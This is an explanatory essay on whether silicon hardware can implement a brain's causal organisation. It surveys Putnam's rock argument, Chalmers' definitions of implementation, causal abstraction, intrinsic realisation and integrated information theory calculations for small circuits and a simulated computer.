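# Can silicon hardware implement the causal organisation of a brain?

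## What the question asks

The question is whether a silicon device could have parts that act on one another in the same pattern as the parts of a brain. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A computer chip contains billions of transistors, silicon switches that also signal to one another. Programs on such chips can already calculate how patches of brain tissue will behave, but philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers disagree about whether a silicon device could also have the brain's pattern of cause and effect. The disagreement matters mostly because of consciousness. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Some researchers think that anything with a brain's causal pattern would be conscious, whatever it was made of. Others think that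 consciousness needs living tissue, or at least something much closer to it than a computer.

### Neurons and transistors

A resting neuron holds a voltage of about 70 thousandths of a volt across its outer membrane, negative on the inside. Protein pumps maintain this voltage by pushing sodium ions out and pulling potassium ions in. The membrane also contains ion channels, protein pores that open or close in response to voltage or to particular chemicals. When the voltage rises past a threshold, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Potassium channels then open and bring the voltage back down. This pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre. At a synapse, the junction with another cell, the spike releases transmitter molecules. These cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving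 neuron, which moves its voltage closer to its own threshold or further from it. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use.

All of this takes energy. The pumps run on ATP, a fuel molecule that cells make mostly using glucose and oxygen from the blood. The whole brain uses roughly 20 watts. The textbook picture is also incomplete. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth lists electromagnetic fields, fine timing relations and transmitters that diffuse freely through tissue among the processes that may matter to what a brain does.

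A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as one whose output is high only when both inputs are high. Designers treat any voltage in an upper band as a 1 and any voltage in a lower band as a 0. Each gate drives its output firmly into one of these bands, so small disturbances die out instead of accumulating. In most chips, a clock signal that oscillates billions of times a second sets when stored values change. Memory holds each 1 or 0 as the charge on a tiny capacitor or as the state of a few transistors that keep one another switched on or off. A finished transistor keeps its original material, whereas a neuron replaces most of its proteins within weeks. This replacement is part of what biologists call autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of its own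 components and boundary.

### Causal organisation and grain

Two thermostats with different wiring can give the same readings at every room temperature. Each has a temperature sensor, a switch that turns on the heating, and a lamp that signals "heating on". In the chained thermostat, the sensor works the switch, and the switch works the lamp. In the forked thermostat, the sensor works the switch and the lamp through separate wires. If both switches are jammed in the off position on a cold day, the chained thermostat's lamp stays dark, while the forked thermostat's lamp lights up although the heating is off. Jamming the switches reveals a difference that no record of normal running, however long, could show.

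The thermostats differ in causal organisation, meaning which parts of a system affect which others and how, including what would happen in states the system is not now in. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a stricter case from the literature on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. Three devices, each built from three two-state units, count eight input pulses and then produce an output. All three step through eight overall states in the same cycle, but the units are wired differently in each. So two systems can do the same thing, and even pass through the same sequence of overall states, without having the same causal organisation.

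Whether two systems match also depends on the grain, or level of detail, of the description. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) define a coarser description as one that groups finer states that are equivalent for some purpose. Physicists, for example, group countless arrangements of gas molecules under one temperature and pressure. Two programs that sort a list by different procedures are the same at the grain of inputs and outputs but different at the grain of steps. A functional duplicate of a brain, a system that does the same thing as the brain, is therefore always a duplicate at some stated grain, such as brain regions, neurons or molecules. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concludes that a system may formally simulate a process at one level and still lack the organisation that matters at another.

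### Implementation, simulation and emulation

A system implements an organisation when its own parts and causal relations match those in the description. David Chalmers made this precise for computations in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. He groups the system's physical states into types and pairs each type with one state in the formal description. The system implements the computation if, whenever the formal rules lead from one state to another, being in a physical state of the type paired with the first reliably causes the system to enter one of the type paired with the second. For anything complicated, the description also lists separate components, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. By this test, only the chained thermostat implements "sensor drives switch, switch drives lamp".

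"Reliably" also covers states the system never enters. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that without a condition like this, almost any object would count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, have since reworked the idea with newer tools for reasoning about causes, because whether a system counts as running a program depends heavily on which pairings between physical and formal states are allowed.

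Simulating a system is weaker than implementing its causal organisation, because it only requires computing a description of the system's behaviour. The computer may or may not share that organisation. Programs model rocks, rivers and planetary systems without turning the computer into any of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* cautions that a river is not a computer just because a program can model it. In brain research, an emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain's function from its measured structure. The term describes how good the simulation is and leaves open whether the machine running it has the brain's causal organisation.

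Researchers disagree about whether a simulation can also be an implementation. Suppose a program models the chained thermostat with three numbers in memory and updates each from the one before. The numbers are physical states, and changing one reliably changes the next, so a definition like Chalmers's could count the program as an implementation. Campero and colleagues explain that defenders of integrated information theory do not count it, because underlying components such as the processor mediate every change. Much of the dispute over silicon is this same disagreement applied to a whole brain. Seth adds that the boundary need not be sharp, because a model built from analogue circuits, or from other physical parts that act on one another, moves closer to implementation as it includes more of the original's causal detail.

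### Three classes of hardware

"Silicon" covers devices with very different causal organisations, and an argument about one class may not carry over to the next.

A stored-program computer fetches instructions and data from memory, executes the instructions and writes back the results, so the same hardware can run any program it has enough memory and time for. Phones, laptops and the graphics processors that run large AI models all work this way. When such a machine simulates a neuron, it stores the neuron as a set of numbers, and the circuits that update those numbers then update many other simulated neurons.

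Digital neuromorphic chips have physical units and connections that engineers lay out to act like neurons and synapses. The units keep their memory close by and exchange spikes. Many of these chips hold the states of several hundred neurons in a small local memory and update them in turn through one shared circuit, so their physical wiring falls somewhere between a brain's and a conventional computer's. Chandaria and colleagues describe spiking chips as having no central clock, with each artificial neuron silent until its neighbours push it past a threshold. This description is somewhat idealised for the digital designs.

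Analogue and memristive circuits compute directly with continuous physical quantities. The voltage on a capacitor can play the role of the voltage across a neuron's membrane and obey much the same equation. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, so a single element can both store the strength of a connection and carry the signal. The drawback is that these circuits depend on the particular piece of hardware. Seth recounts how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure programmable, nominally digital chips and found that some of the resulting circuits relied on where their components sat in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Engineers impose the clean separation of program from hardware, and silicon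 behaves quite differently without it.

### Three strengths of limit

Claims that silicon "cannot" do something vary in strength as well as in target.

Some limits would hold in principle, however much speed or memory the hardware had. Turing machines, the idealised devices that mathematicians use to define what a program can do, can compute only a tiny fraction of all mathematical functions. If a brain's workings depended on a function they cannot compute, no program could reproduce those workings.

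Other limits are physical and apply to a class of hardware. An analogue circuit can respond differently to every value of a continuously varying voltage, but a digital circuit made of the same material cannot, because its gates force each voltage into one of two bands.

Other things are merely impractical, such as a simulation that is too expensive for anyone to run or a chip with more connections than current factories can make. Better engineering might remove these limits.

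It is often hard to tell how strong a claim an author is making. For example, Seth reports the philosopher Rosa Cao's point about nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. This sounds like a practical objection, but Campero and colleagues read Cao's wider argument as a claim that, under the laws of nature, what a brain structure does is inseparable from what it is made of. The two readings call for different evidence, since better sensors would answer only the practical objection.

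### Two questions

The implementation question is whether some class of silicon hardware can have the causal organisation of a brain at some level of detail. The consciousness question is whether what silicon leaves out matters to being conscious. Evidence about chips and neurons bears directly on the implementation question, but it bears on the consciousness question only when combined with a view about what consciousness requires.

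Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. It is narrower than functionalism in general, which ties mental states to the roles they play in a system and allows that some of those roles may not be computational. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Searle coined the term for the idea that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states; Seth uses it for the claim that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Chandaria and colleagues describe the two camps as disagreeing about the coarsest level of description that still captures everything consciousness depends on. Computational functionalists think this is the level of the algorithm, while biological naturalists think it is lower,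 in the physical detail.

Substrate flexibility lies between the camps. It is the claim that a mental state can occur in some materials other than living tissue, though not necessarily in all. Computational functionalism implies it, at least for materials that can run the right computations, and the neuron-replacement thought experiment is the best-known argument for it. Substrate flexibility does not imply computational functionalism, because someone could accept that a silicon system has a mind and still deny that it has one because of its computations.

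A familiar argument, which goes back to Searle, is that a simulated brain will not be conscious, just as a simulated hurricane does not make the computer wet. This treats the two questions as one. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really adds. Whether a simulation produces the real thing depends on whether that thing consists in its material effects or in its abstract pattern, and the argument assumes the first about consciousness without defending it. Chalmers holds that minds are like calculators, because any change that preserves a system's causal organisation also preserves its mind, which is not true of digestion. Stevan Harnad, in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), compares cognition to a furnace, whose causal structure a computer can simulate but not implement. Each comparison restates a position and is not evidence for it.

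The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that one kind of sceptic has to establish both that some capacity is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. People who prove only one of these claims often write as if they had proved both.

In a brain, neurons in higher and lower visual areas drive one another at the same time. Chandaria and colleagues say that in the machines that run today's AI models, the transistors computing one part of a network do not act back on those computing another; a fixed schedule moves data between memory and processor. If they are right, these machines lack, at the level of their physical components, an organisation that brains have. The argument then succeeds on implementation, but it does not yet show that the machines are not conscious. A computational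 functionalist will say that the program computes the same mutual dependencies either way, and that this is enough for consciousness. To answer, the sceptic must add that consciousness needs physical parts that really do constrain one another. That premise may be true, but a sceptic who adopts it can no longer object to silicon as such, because engineers could wire a neuromorphic chip to meet the requirement.

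## When a physical system counts as implementing an organisation

The claim that silicon can have a brain's causal organisation means little if every object can have it. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for something close to this when he tried to prove that every ordinary object runs every automaton. He was arguing against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right automaton. Most later definitions of implementation, including those now used in the dispute over chips and brains, are attempts to identify what goes wrong in his proof.

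### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system, meaning any object its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) works through the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 as the example.

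The proof's one physical premise is that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly. He divides the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals and defines s₁ as the collection of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ as the collection for the second, and so on up to s₇. Because no total state recurs, the collections do not overlap.

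An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through ABABABA over seven steps. The rock can be said to be in physical state a whenever its total state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in physical state b whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆. It then goes through abababa, which matches the automaton's sequence if a is paired with A and b with B. Putnam adds that the rock's state in one minute, together with the laws of physics and the conditions around it, determines its state in the next, so that a causes b. The same method works for any other automaton. Each state in its sequence is paired with a successive interval, and intervals paired with the same automaton state are grouped into one physical state. With short enough intervals, the rock could go through a long run of a brain simulation in the same seven minutes.

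John Searle made a similar claim with a less technical argument. As Oron Shagrir recounts, Searle held that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer.

Chalmers does not rely on the obvious objection that a and b are arbitrary lists rather than real states of the rock. He doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

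### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects instead that the rock only happens to go from a to b. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither list. Putnam's argument that a determines b uses information about the rock's surroundings during the following minute. Chalmers points out that this is cheating, because fixing what happens to the rock during that minute more or less fixes its state. The construction also leaves out states that the automaton never enters on this run. If the automaton's rule includes an unused step from C to D, Putnam has not defined a physical state corresponding to C.

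Chalmers then shows that a defender of Putnam can easily meet both objections if the object contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whichever position someone leaves it, such as scratch marks on a rock. With the dial in position 1, the defender pairs the clock's successive states with the automaton's run from its usual starting state. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, the defender pairs dial position 2 with a run that starts from one of them, and continues until every state is covered. Every conditional of the form "if it were in C, it would go to D" is then true, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

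Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Their states form a chain with no branches, which a wind-up toy or a videotape can follow. In an automaton with inputs, the next state depends on the input as well as the present state. In *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, Zenil (2013) proposes measuring this kind of sensitivity by starting a system from many different conditions and using a compression program to gauge how much its behaviour changes. A rock would presumably score low, but the score measures only how programmable a system is, not which organisation it has.

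Inputs leave another loophole. One device could output zero for every number it receives, while a second could test whether the number is prime and then output zero either way. Their internal workings would be very different, yet Chalmers proves that the first device implements the prime-testing automaton if it also has a dial and a memory that records every input. The record of inputs always determines which state the prime-tester would be in, so each record can be mapped to that state. On this definition, two people who behaved alike would share all their mental states as long as each carried a dial and a running video camera.

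### States built from parts

Chalmers objects that these definitions treat the whole state of a machine as a single item with no internal structure. He replaces them with the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each component. Its rule gives each component's next value as a function of the previous values and the inputs. He relies on this kind of description when he requires each component to have its own physical counterpart, which he takes here to be a separate region of the system.

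Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a machine small enough to check by hand. It has two components, x and y, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1.

| Now (x, y) | Next, if the input is 0 | Next, if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
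| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the machine starts at (0, 1) and its input stays at 0, it alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the same pattern as Putnam's ABABABA. Someone could also treat the rock as having two components, with its left half standing for x and its right half for y, and apply Putnam's trick to each half. The left half then counts as 0 in odd minutes and 1 in even minutes, and the right half does the opposite.

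The match fails as soon as someone interferes. If someone forces x to 1 in the third minute, when the machine is at (0, 1), and leaves y alone, the machine is then at (1, 1) and, according to the table, stays there. For the rock to do the same, putting its left half into one of its even-minute conditions would have to make its right half return to one of its odd-minute conditions a minute later. Nothing in the rock connects the halves in this way, so the right half would drift on as before. Nothing that happens to the rock works as an input of 1, either. The rock matches only two of the table's eight entries, and it matches those only because nobody disturbed it.

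The requirement quickly becomes harder to meet as components are added. A machine with 300 two-valued components has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and for each state, an object implementing the machine must meet a separate condition about what would happen next. Almost no object therefore implements a brain-sized automaton by accident.

Curtis Brown argues that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers wanted to exclude, so dividing states into components rules these out only when the automaton also has inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, grants for the sake of argument that a rock may not implement a whole automaton, but claims that over a limited period it implements the trace, the sequence of states that the automaton actually goes through. He asks why anything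 more should matter to experience. Campero and colleagues describe the worry as a mismatch, because what a system computes depends on what it would have done, whereas consciousness seems to depend only on what it does. Chalmers acknowledges a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of the system could really change what the system is experiencing. This worry about experience is a serious problem for computational functionalism, but not for the definition of implementation, because the rock still lacks the machine's causal organisation whether or not a mind needs one.

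### Triviality returns

Chalmers' rule that each component must have its own region fits a circuit diagram better than it fits a trained neural network, where information about one thing is usually spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible recoding of the system's variables before matching them to components. They describe a network trained to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm computes whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. No unit or group of units in the network held these two results. The researchers found them by rotating the axes, which means treating weighted sums of several units' activity as the variables.

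Recoding can also recover a variable that no component records. Suppose a circuit records whether the first pair match, but not whether the second pair do, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Comparing its record with its answer shows whether the second pair match, so there is a reversible recoding under which the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. However, changing one of the algorithm's variables may then require rewiring two of the circuit's components at once.

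If any recoding is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided it gives the right answers, has room for the algorithm, and has layers that map their inputs roughly one-to-one. This is Geiger and colleagues' account of a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. The result is similar to Chalmers' recorder example. A layer that maps its inputs one-to-one keeps all the information in them, so a suitable recoding can recover whatever some other algorithm would have computed. These recodings exist mathematically but are extremely convoluted, and Sutter and colleagues could not train even multi-layered reversible networks to find them.

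One remedy is to admit only linear recodings, such as rotations, but at least one small network is known to store sequences non-linearly. Another is to require natural variables, which revives the distinction that Chalmers thought nobody could draw. A third is to require an independent account of what the internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition and ask more of explanations. They say an algorithm explains a network's success only if it helps predict what the network will do with new material, such as arrows instead of faces. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it will not settle whether a chip has a brain's organisation, because what counts as a good explanation depends on what someone wants to predict. Taken strictly, Chalmers' rule about separate regions would exclude the contorted recodings, but also the harmless rotation and probably much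 of what brains do.

Derek Shiller, one of Campero's co-authors, restricts which parts count instead of which recodings are allowed. In *Functionalism, Integrity, and Digital Consciousness* (2024), he proposes that whatever fills a role in the organisation must correspond straightforwardly to the system's material components, play the role through its own internal causal powers, and persist over time. A list of momentary states of a rock fails all three conditions, and Shiller thinks the neural networks that run on today's computers do too.

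### Computation hidden in the mapping

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) use physics to look for a method of finding every computation that a given system performs, including systems such as cells and brains that nobody designed as computers. An engineer decides in advance which voltages in a computer stand for which symbols, but nobody has made such a decision for a brain. They show that many systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on how one decodes the systems' states.

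Their definition uses two rules of change. The rule f describes how the physical system moves from one state to another, and the rule g does the same for the computation. An encoding φ assigns to each computational state y its own set of physical states, with no overlap between sets. The physical system emulates the computation if, for every y and every pair of times t and t′,

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

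The condition requires that, for every y, a system that starts in any physical state that stands for y will be, at t′, in a state that stands for whatever the computation would have reached by then. Because it covers every y, the condition also constrains what the system would have done from other starting states, which Putnam's version did not.

An object with a clock and a dial could still pass, so Wolpert and Korbel add that the mapping must not do any serious computation itself. In the extreme case, the encoding works out the final answer and stores it in the starting state, so the physical system, which could be a rock, only has to stay unchanged. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* illustrates the same fault with a list of consecutive integers, which "implements" any machine if one pairs each number N with the machine's Nth step. The list doesn't supply those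 steps, so someone has to run the machine to find them.

Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the encoding and decoding to polynomial time, meaning that the work may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This excludes the most complex mappings, but the decoder could still perform any computation that takes only polynomial time. Their definition also pairs whole states with whole states, so a system could satisfy it by computing what a brain computes, even if its parts do not affect one another as neurons do.

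### Whether computation needs an interpreter

Some critics draw a stronger conclusion from this freedom of choice. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published by Google DeepMind, Lerchner (2026) argues that physics is continuous and contains no symbols. He says an agent who already has experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, must divide the continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. In his view, computation is therefore a description that presupposes experience, so it cannot produce experience. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program.

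Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, supports a similar view with an example of two identical computers. We read a string of bits as the number N in one and as 10 to the power N in the other, so the operation that counts as addition in the first counts as multiplication in the second. Even a single logic gate can be read in two ways. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0.

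Chalmers' definition largely avoids the problem these examples raise, because it doesn't depend on what the states mean. Under both readings of the gate, the output voltage is high exactly when both input voltages are high. Renaming the voltages doesn't change which parts affect which, and the same is true of the two computers. The examples do count against the view that a mind depends on which numbers a machine is computing.

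Regrouping physical states is harder to dismiss than renaming them. Suppose a component has two input voltages, each low or high, and outputs their average, which can be low, middling or high. If only a high output counts as 1, the component computes AND. If only a middling output counts as 1, it computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. These structures differ whatever the states are called, because changing one input always changes the output of exclusive-or but often leaves the output of AND unchanged. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the component has both organisations and that nobody needs to choose between them. Shagrir objects that if one system implements two automata at once, and each is enough for a different mind, the system would seem to have two minds. He argues that such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

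We can narrow the choice by looking at what the rest of the machine responds to. If the next component switches only when it receives a high voltage, the difference between low and middling voltages has no further effects, so the machine's own behaviour is a reason to prefer AND. Ordinary digital chips go further, because each gate pushes its output into one of two voltage bands, whether or not anyone is observing it. The gate therefore does the dividing up that Lerchner assigns to the mapmaker.

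Worden describes a cleaning robot that builds a map of the obstacles in a room and stores it in a code that only its designer knows. He says that nothing inside the computer determines which memory locations refer to which obstacle. But he grants that the robot's motors and steering decode the map every time the robot avoids a chair. Motors have no experiences, so at least this kind of decoding does not need a conscious mapmaker.

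Lerchner and Worden could still argue that consciousness has to be about things, and that only an agent that is already conscious can make a state be about something. A computational functionalist will deny this, so the argument needs independent support. Worden accepts that his reasoning applies to brains as well, because spikes need decoding as much as voltages do. He infers that brains must do something besides compute, and suggests an analogue model of three-dimensional space, which would need little or no decoding. If he is right, the obstacle is digital coding rather than silicon, since engineers can build analogue models too.

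### Simulated storms

Worden also holds that a computer running a simulation contains no simulated things, only electronics that people interpret. The familiar remark that a simulated storm makes nobody wet rests on the same idea. Kanai and Ma agree that the simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, but they reply that the remark conflates several relations that need separate names.

A computer externally simulates a storm when somebody interprets its numbers as pressure, temperature and wind. It would duplicate the storm only if it also reproduced the air and water. An intermediate possibility is that the computer has the storm's pattern of cause and effect without its materials. In a weather model, the number for pressure in one patch of sky changes the numbers for neighbouring patches at the next step, so some of the storm's organisation may well be present in the machine at a coarse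 grain. That organisation does not make the machine wet, because wetness requires water.

So the analogy holds for rain but not for calculators, and we cannot use it to determine which of them consciousness resembles. Kanai and Ma add that the answer can depend on whether we look for effects inside or outside the simulation, since simulated water will not wet the desk but can make a simulated body float, sink or cool down. The analogy also has no bearing on whether a computer has the brain's organisation, because a computer that stays dry might or might not have it.

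### Intrinsic causal-computational realisation

In their own proposal, Kanai and Ma try to keep Chalmers' counterfactuals while excluding states that exist only in an observer's code. They sort a system's physical states into groups and call the sorting intrinsic if it meets five conditions. Physical causes inside the system must move it from one group to the next. Interventions must have systematic effects on those transitions. The structure must stay the same if the groups are renamed. Each group must be defined by what it does, not by what it means to someone. Finally, the present group, the input and any intervention must together determine the next group.

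A system M then realises the organisation of a brain B if both have intrinsic sortings that match one-to-one in their states, inputs, possible interventions and possible measurements. Write s for a state of the brain, a for an intervention, ω for the inputs to come, Δ for the rule that gives the next state, and h for the matching. The central requirement is

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(ω)).

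If we intervene on the brain and then look up the matching state of M, we must get the same result as if we had made the matching intervention on M directly. Measurements of the brain's internal parts must also agree with measurements of the matching parts of M. M must be a working physical system, not a stored description, and it must include any parts of the body or environment that belong to the organisation in question.

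The two-component machine meets the definition if it is built from two registers that overwrite their contents at each step. A circuit with separate parts for x and y for each step, each used once, produces the same outputs until its parts run out, but it does not meet the definition. Holding y at 1 throughout means holding one register in the first device and a whole series of parts in the circuit, so the interventions do not match. A table that lists the right output for every history of inputs also fails, because nothing in it plays the role of y.

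Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, anything that realises a conscious brain's organisation is conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the premise. Their definition allows only "admissible" interventions and measurements, those that belong to the system's own physical organisation, and much of the old argument about natural states could recur over what counts as admissible. They also answer Maudlin by excluding components that are idle while the system runs. But many neurons are silent at any moment, and a brain's responses to other inputs depend on them. One can reply that a silent neuron still receives signals and so is not idle in the way that disconnected machinery is, but the definition must distinguish the two cases carefully.

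### A conventional computer running a brain model

Suppose a stored-program computer runs a detailed model of a brain, storing a few numbers for each neuron. By Putnam's standard, the computer implements the brain's organisation, and so does the desk it stands on. The serious accounts differ on whether the computer does.

Under Chalmers' definition, the computer implements the automaton that the model describes, at the model's grain, much as the program that modelled the chained thermostat could count as an implementation. Each model neuron has its own memory cells, and changing one neuron's number changes the numbers for the neurons it connects to. This holds only if we read the memory at the end of each full update, because halfway through some cells hold new values and others old ones. The computer also meets the permissive definition of Geiger and colleagues, with only a simple recoding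 of bits into numbers. It passes Wolpert and Korbel's test too, with a decoding that its programmers know in advance, although a model that runs slower than a brain would need an adjustment for time.

A program that models a brain's neurons on a conventional computer fails Shiller's conditions. One memory cell affects another only through the processor, not by its own powers. The operating system may also move a neuron's numbers to a different part of the memory while the program runs, so no single piece of hardware serves as that neuron throughout. Lerchner and Worden would call the running program a simulation that people interpret.

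Kanai and Ma accept clocked memory cells as a realisation of their two-component machine, which suggests that a brain model could qualify, but they leave the question open. Their test seems to make the answer depend on details that a programmer might choose without much thought. A program that overwrites each neuron's value resembles those memory cells, whereas one that writes every time step to a new location resembles the circuit that failed the test, even if both do the same arithmetic. Kanai and Ma could reply that a unit need not be a fixed piece of hardware and may be a combination of pieces. Defenders of integrated information theory reject this and assess the hardware's own elements.

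The disagreement is mostly about the processor. Having something between one model neuron and the next cannot be enough to disqualify the computer, because a real neuron's spike also affects its neighbour only through transmitter molecules and channels. But a synapse serves one connection, while the processor serves all of them. Damage to a synapse reduces one neuron's influence on one other, whereas damage to the circuit that does the arithmetic changes every connection in the model together. A description of the computer can therefore match the brain's organisation neuron for neuron only if it leaves the processor out.

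## Calculating the causal structure of a computer

The dispute over the processor would be easier to judge if we could measure causal structure without first favouring one description of the machine. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is an attempt to do this. It is the only prominent theory of consciousness whose proponents have calculated the causal structure of computer hardware, though only for a tiny, idealised computer.

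Tononi and his collaborators start from the claim that every experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders and has internal structure. They require whatever underlies an experience to have five matching features, defined purely as powers to affect things and be affected. These requirements include neither cells nor programs, so the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* distinguishes IIT from both computational functionalism and biological naturalism.

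### From units to Φ

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022) sets out the current version of the calculation. An analyst chooses a set of units that each have a limited number of states and change in discrete steps. She sets the units to each possible combination of states and finds the probability of every combination at the next step. The calculation uses only these probabilities, so two systems with the same probabilities get the same result, even if one is silicon and the other is living tissue.

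The two-component machine from the last section is small enough to show where the numbers come from. The calculation holds everything outside the system fixed, so suppose the input stays at 0. Then x and y copy each other at every step, and (0, 1) always leads to (1, 0). If s is the present state and s̄ a possible next state, the information that s specifies about s̄ is

p(s̄ | s) × log₂ [p(s̄ | s) ÷ p(s̄)],

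where p(s̄) is the probability of s̄ averaged over all starting states. Here (1, 0) is certain to come next, while its average probability is one in four, so the result is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. A similar calculation for the previous state also gives 2. In a noisier machine the first factor would be below 1, which penalises systems whose effects are spread thinly over many states.

Next the analyst cuts the system by replacing signals between its parts with random noise. If she cuts the signal from y to x, the machine reaches (1, 0) only half the time, and the loss is 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1. She tries every way of dividing the system, including cuts that block influence in only one direction, and finds the one that causes the least loss after adjusting for how many connections it could affect. The system's integrated information, φs, is the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses under that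 cut. If y instead ignored x and kept its own value, cutting the signal from x to y would cause no loss, and φs would be zero. It is also zero for any larger system in which one part drives the rest and nothing acts back on it.

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φs above zero. The analyst keeps the set with the highest value, which IIT's proponents call a complex, and rejects the sets that overlap with it. In one example with three noisy units, a, B and C, the pair aB has a φs of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for a alone and 0.13 for all three. The pair is therefore a complex, and C is part of its surroundings. The analyst is meant to choose the grain in the same way, by also comparing larger and smaller units and longer and shorter time steps.

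The last stage describes the causal structure within the complex. A group of units contributes a "distinction" if its present state has a cause and an effect inside the complex that every cut would alter. "Relations" join distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. It measures how much structure a set of units contains, unlike φs, which measures how strongly the set is integrated.

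Networks with the same number of units can have very different causal structures. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares several networks of six units. If one unit is a bottleneck between all the others, the largest complex has only two units. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour forms a complex of all six, but its Φ is only 7.65. A lattice of specialised units with many cross-connections has a Φ of 11,452, with 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Proponents think much of the cerebral cortex, especially towards the back, is wired like the lattice. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cortex but seems not to contribute to consciousness, which they attribute to its division into modules.

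### Three coin counters

The three pulse counters described at the start, which could count coins at a tollbooth, come from the same work. The values below are for the state 100, one coin after the reset.

| Device | φs of all three units | Outcome | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | One complex | 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | One complex | 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | Three separate complexes | Low in each |

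The third device does not form a single integrated system because its unit A affects B and C, but neither affects A. Ordinary binary counters have much the same one-way wiring, in which the fastest-changing digit drives the slower ones.

These differences don't depend on any theory of consciousness. Forcing the units into different states and recording the results would show that the three devices respond differently. Chalmers' combinatorial state automaton, which describes a machine component by component, would also distinguish them. IIT adds a boundary around the parts that belong together and a number for the structure inside it.

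### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a basic stored-program computer and the system it was simulating in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) summarise the main example in *Only what exists can cause*. The computer has 117 logic gates and is functionally equivalent to the system it simulates, the target, which has four logic gates called P, Q, R and S.

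The four-gate target is a single complex with a φs above zero and many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a φs above zero, but their internal structures are trivial and unrelated to the target's. These structures stay the same whichever system the computer is programmed to simulate.

A single harmless cut is enough to prove that the whole computer has a φs of zero. In an ordinary computer, an obvious place to cut is between the clock and the other circuits, since the clock drives them and they do not act back on it. It is harder to show that no large part of the computer forms a rich complex. The 117 gates have about 10³⁵ subsets, far too many to check individually, so the argument has to rely on how the gates are connected.

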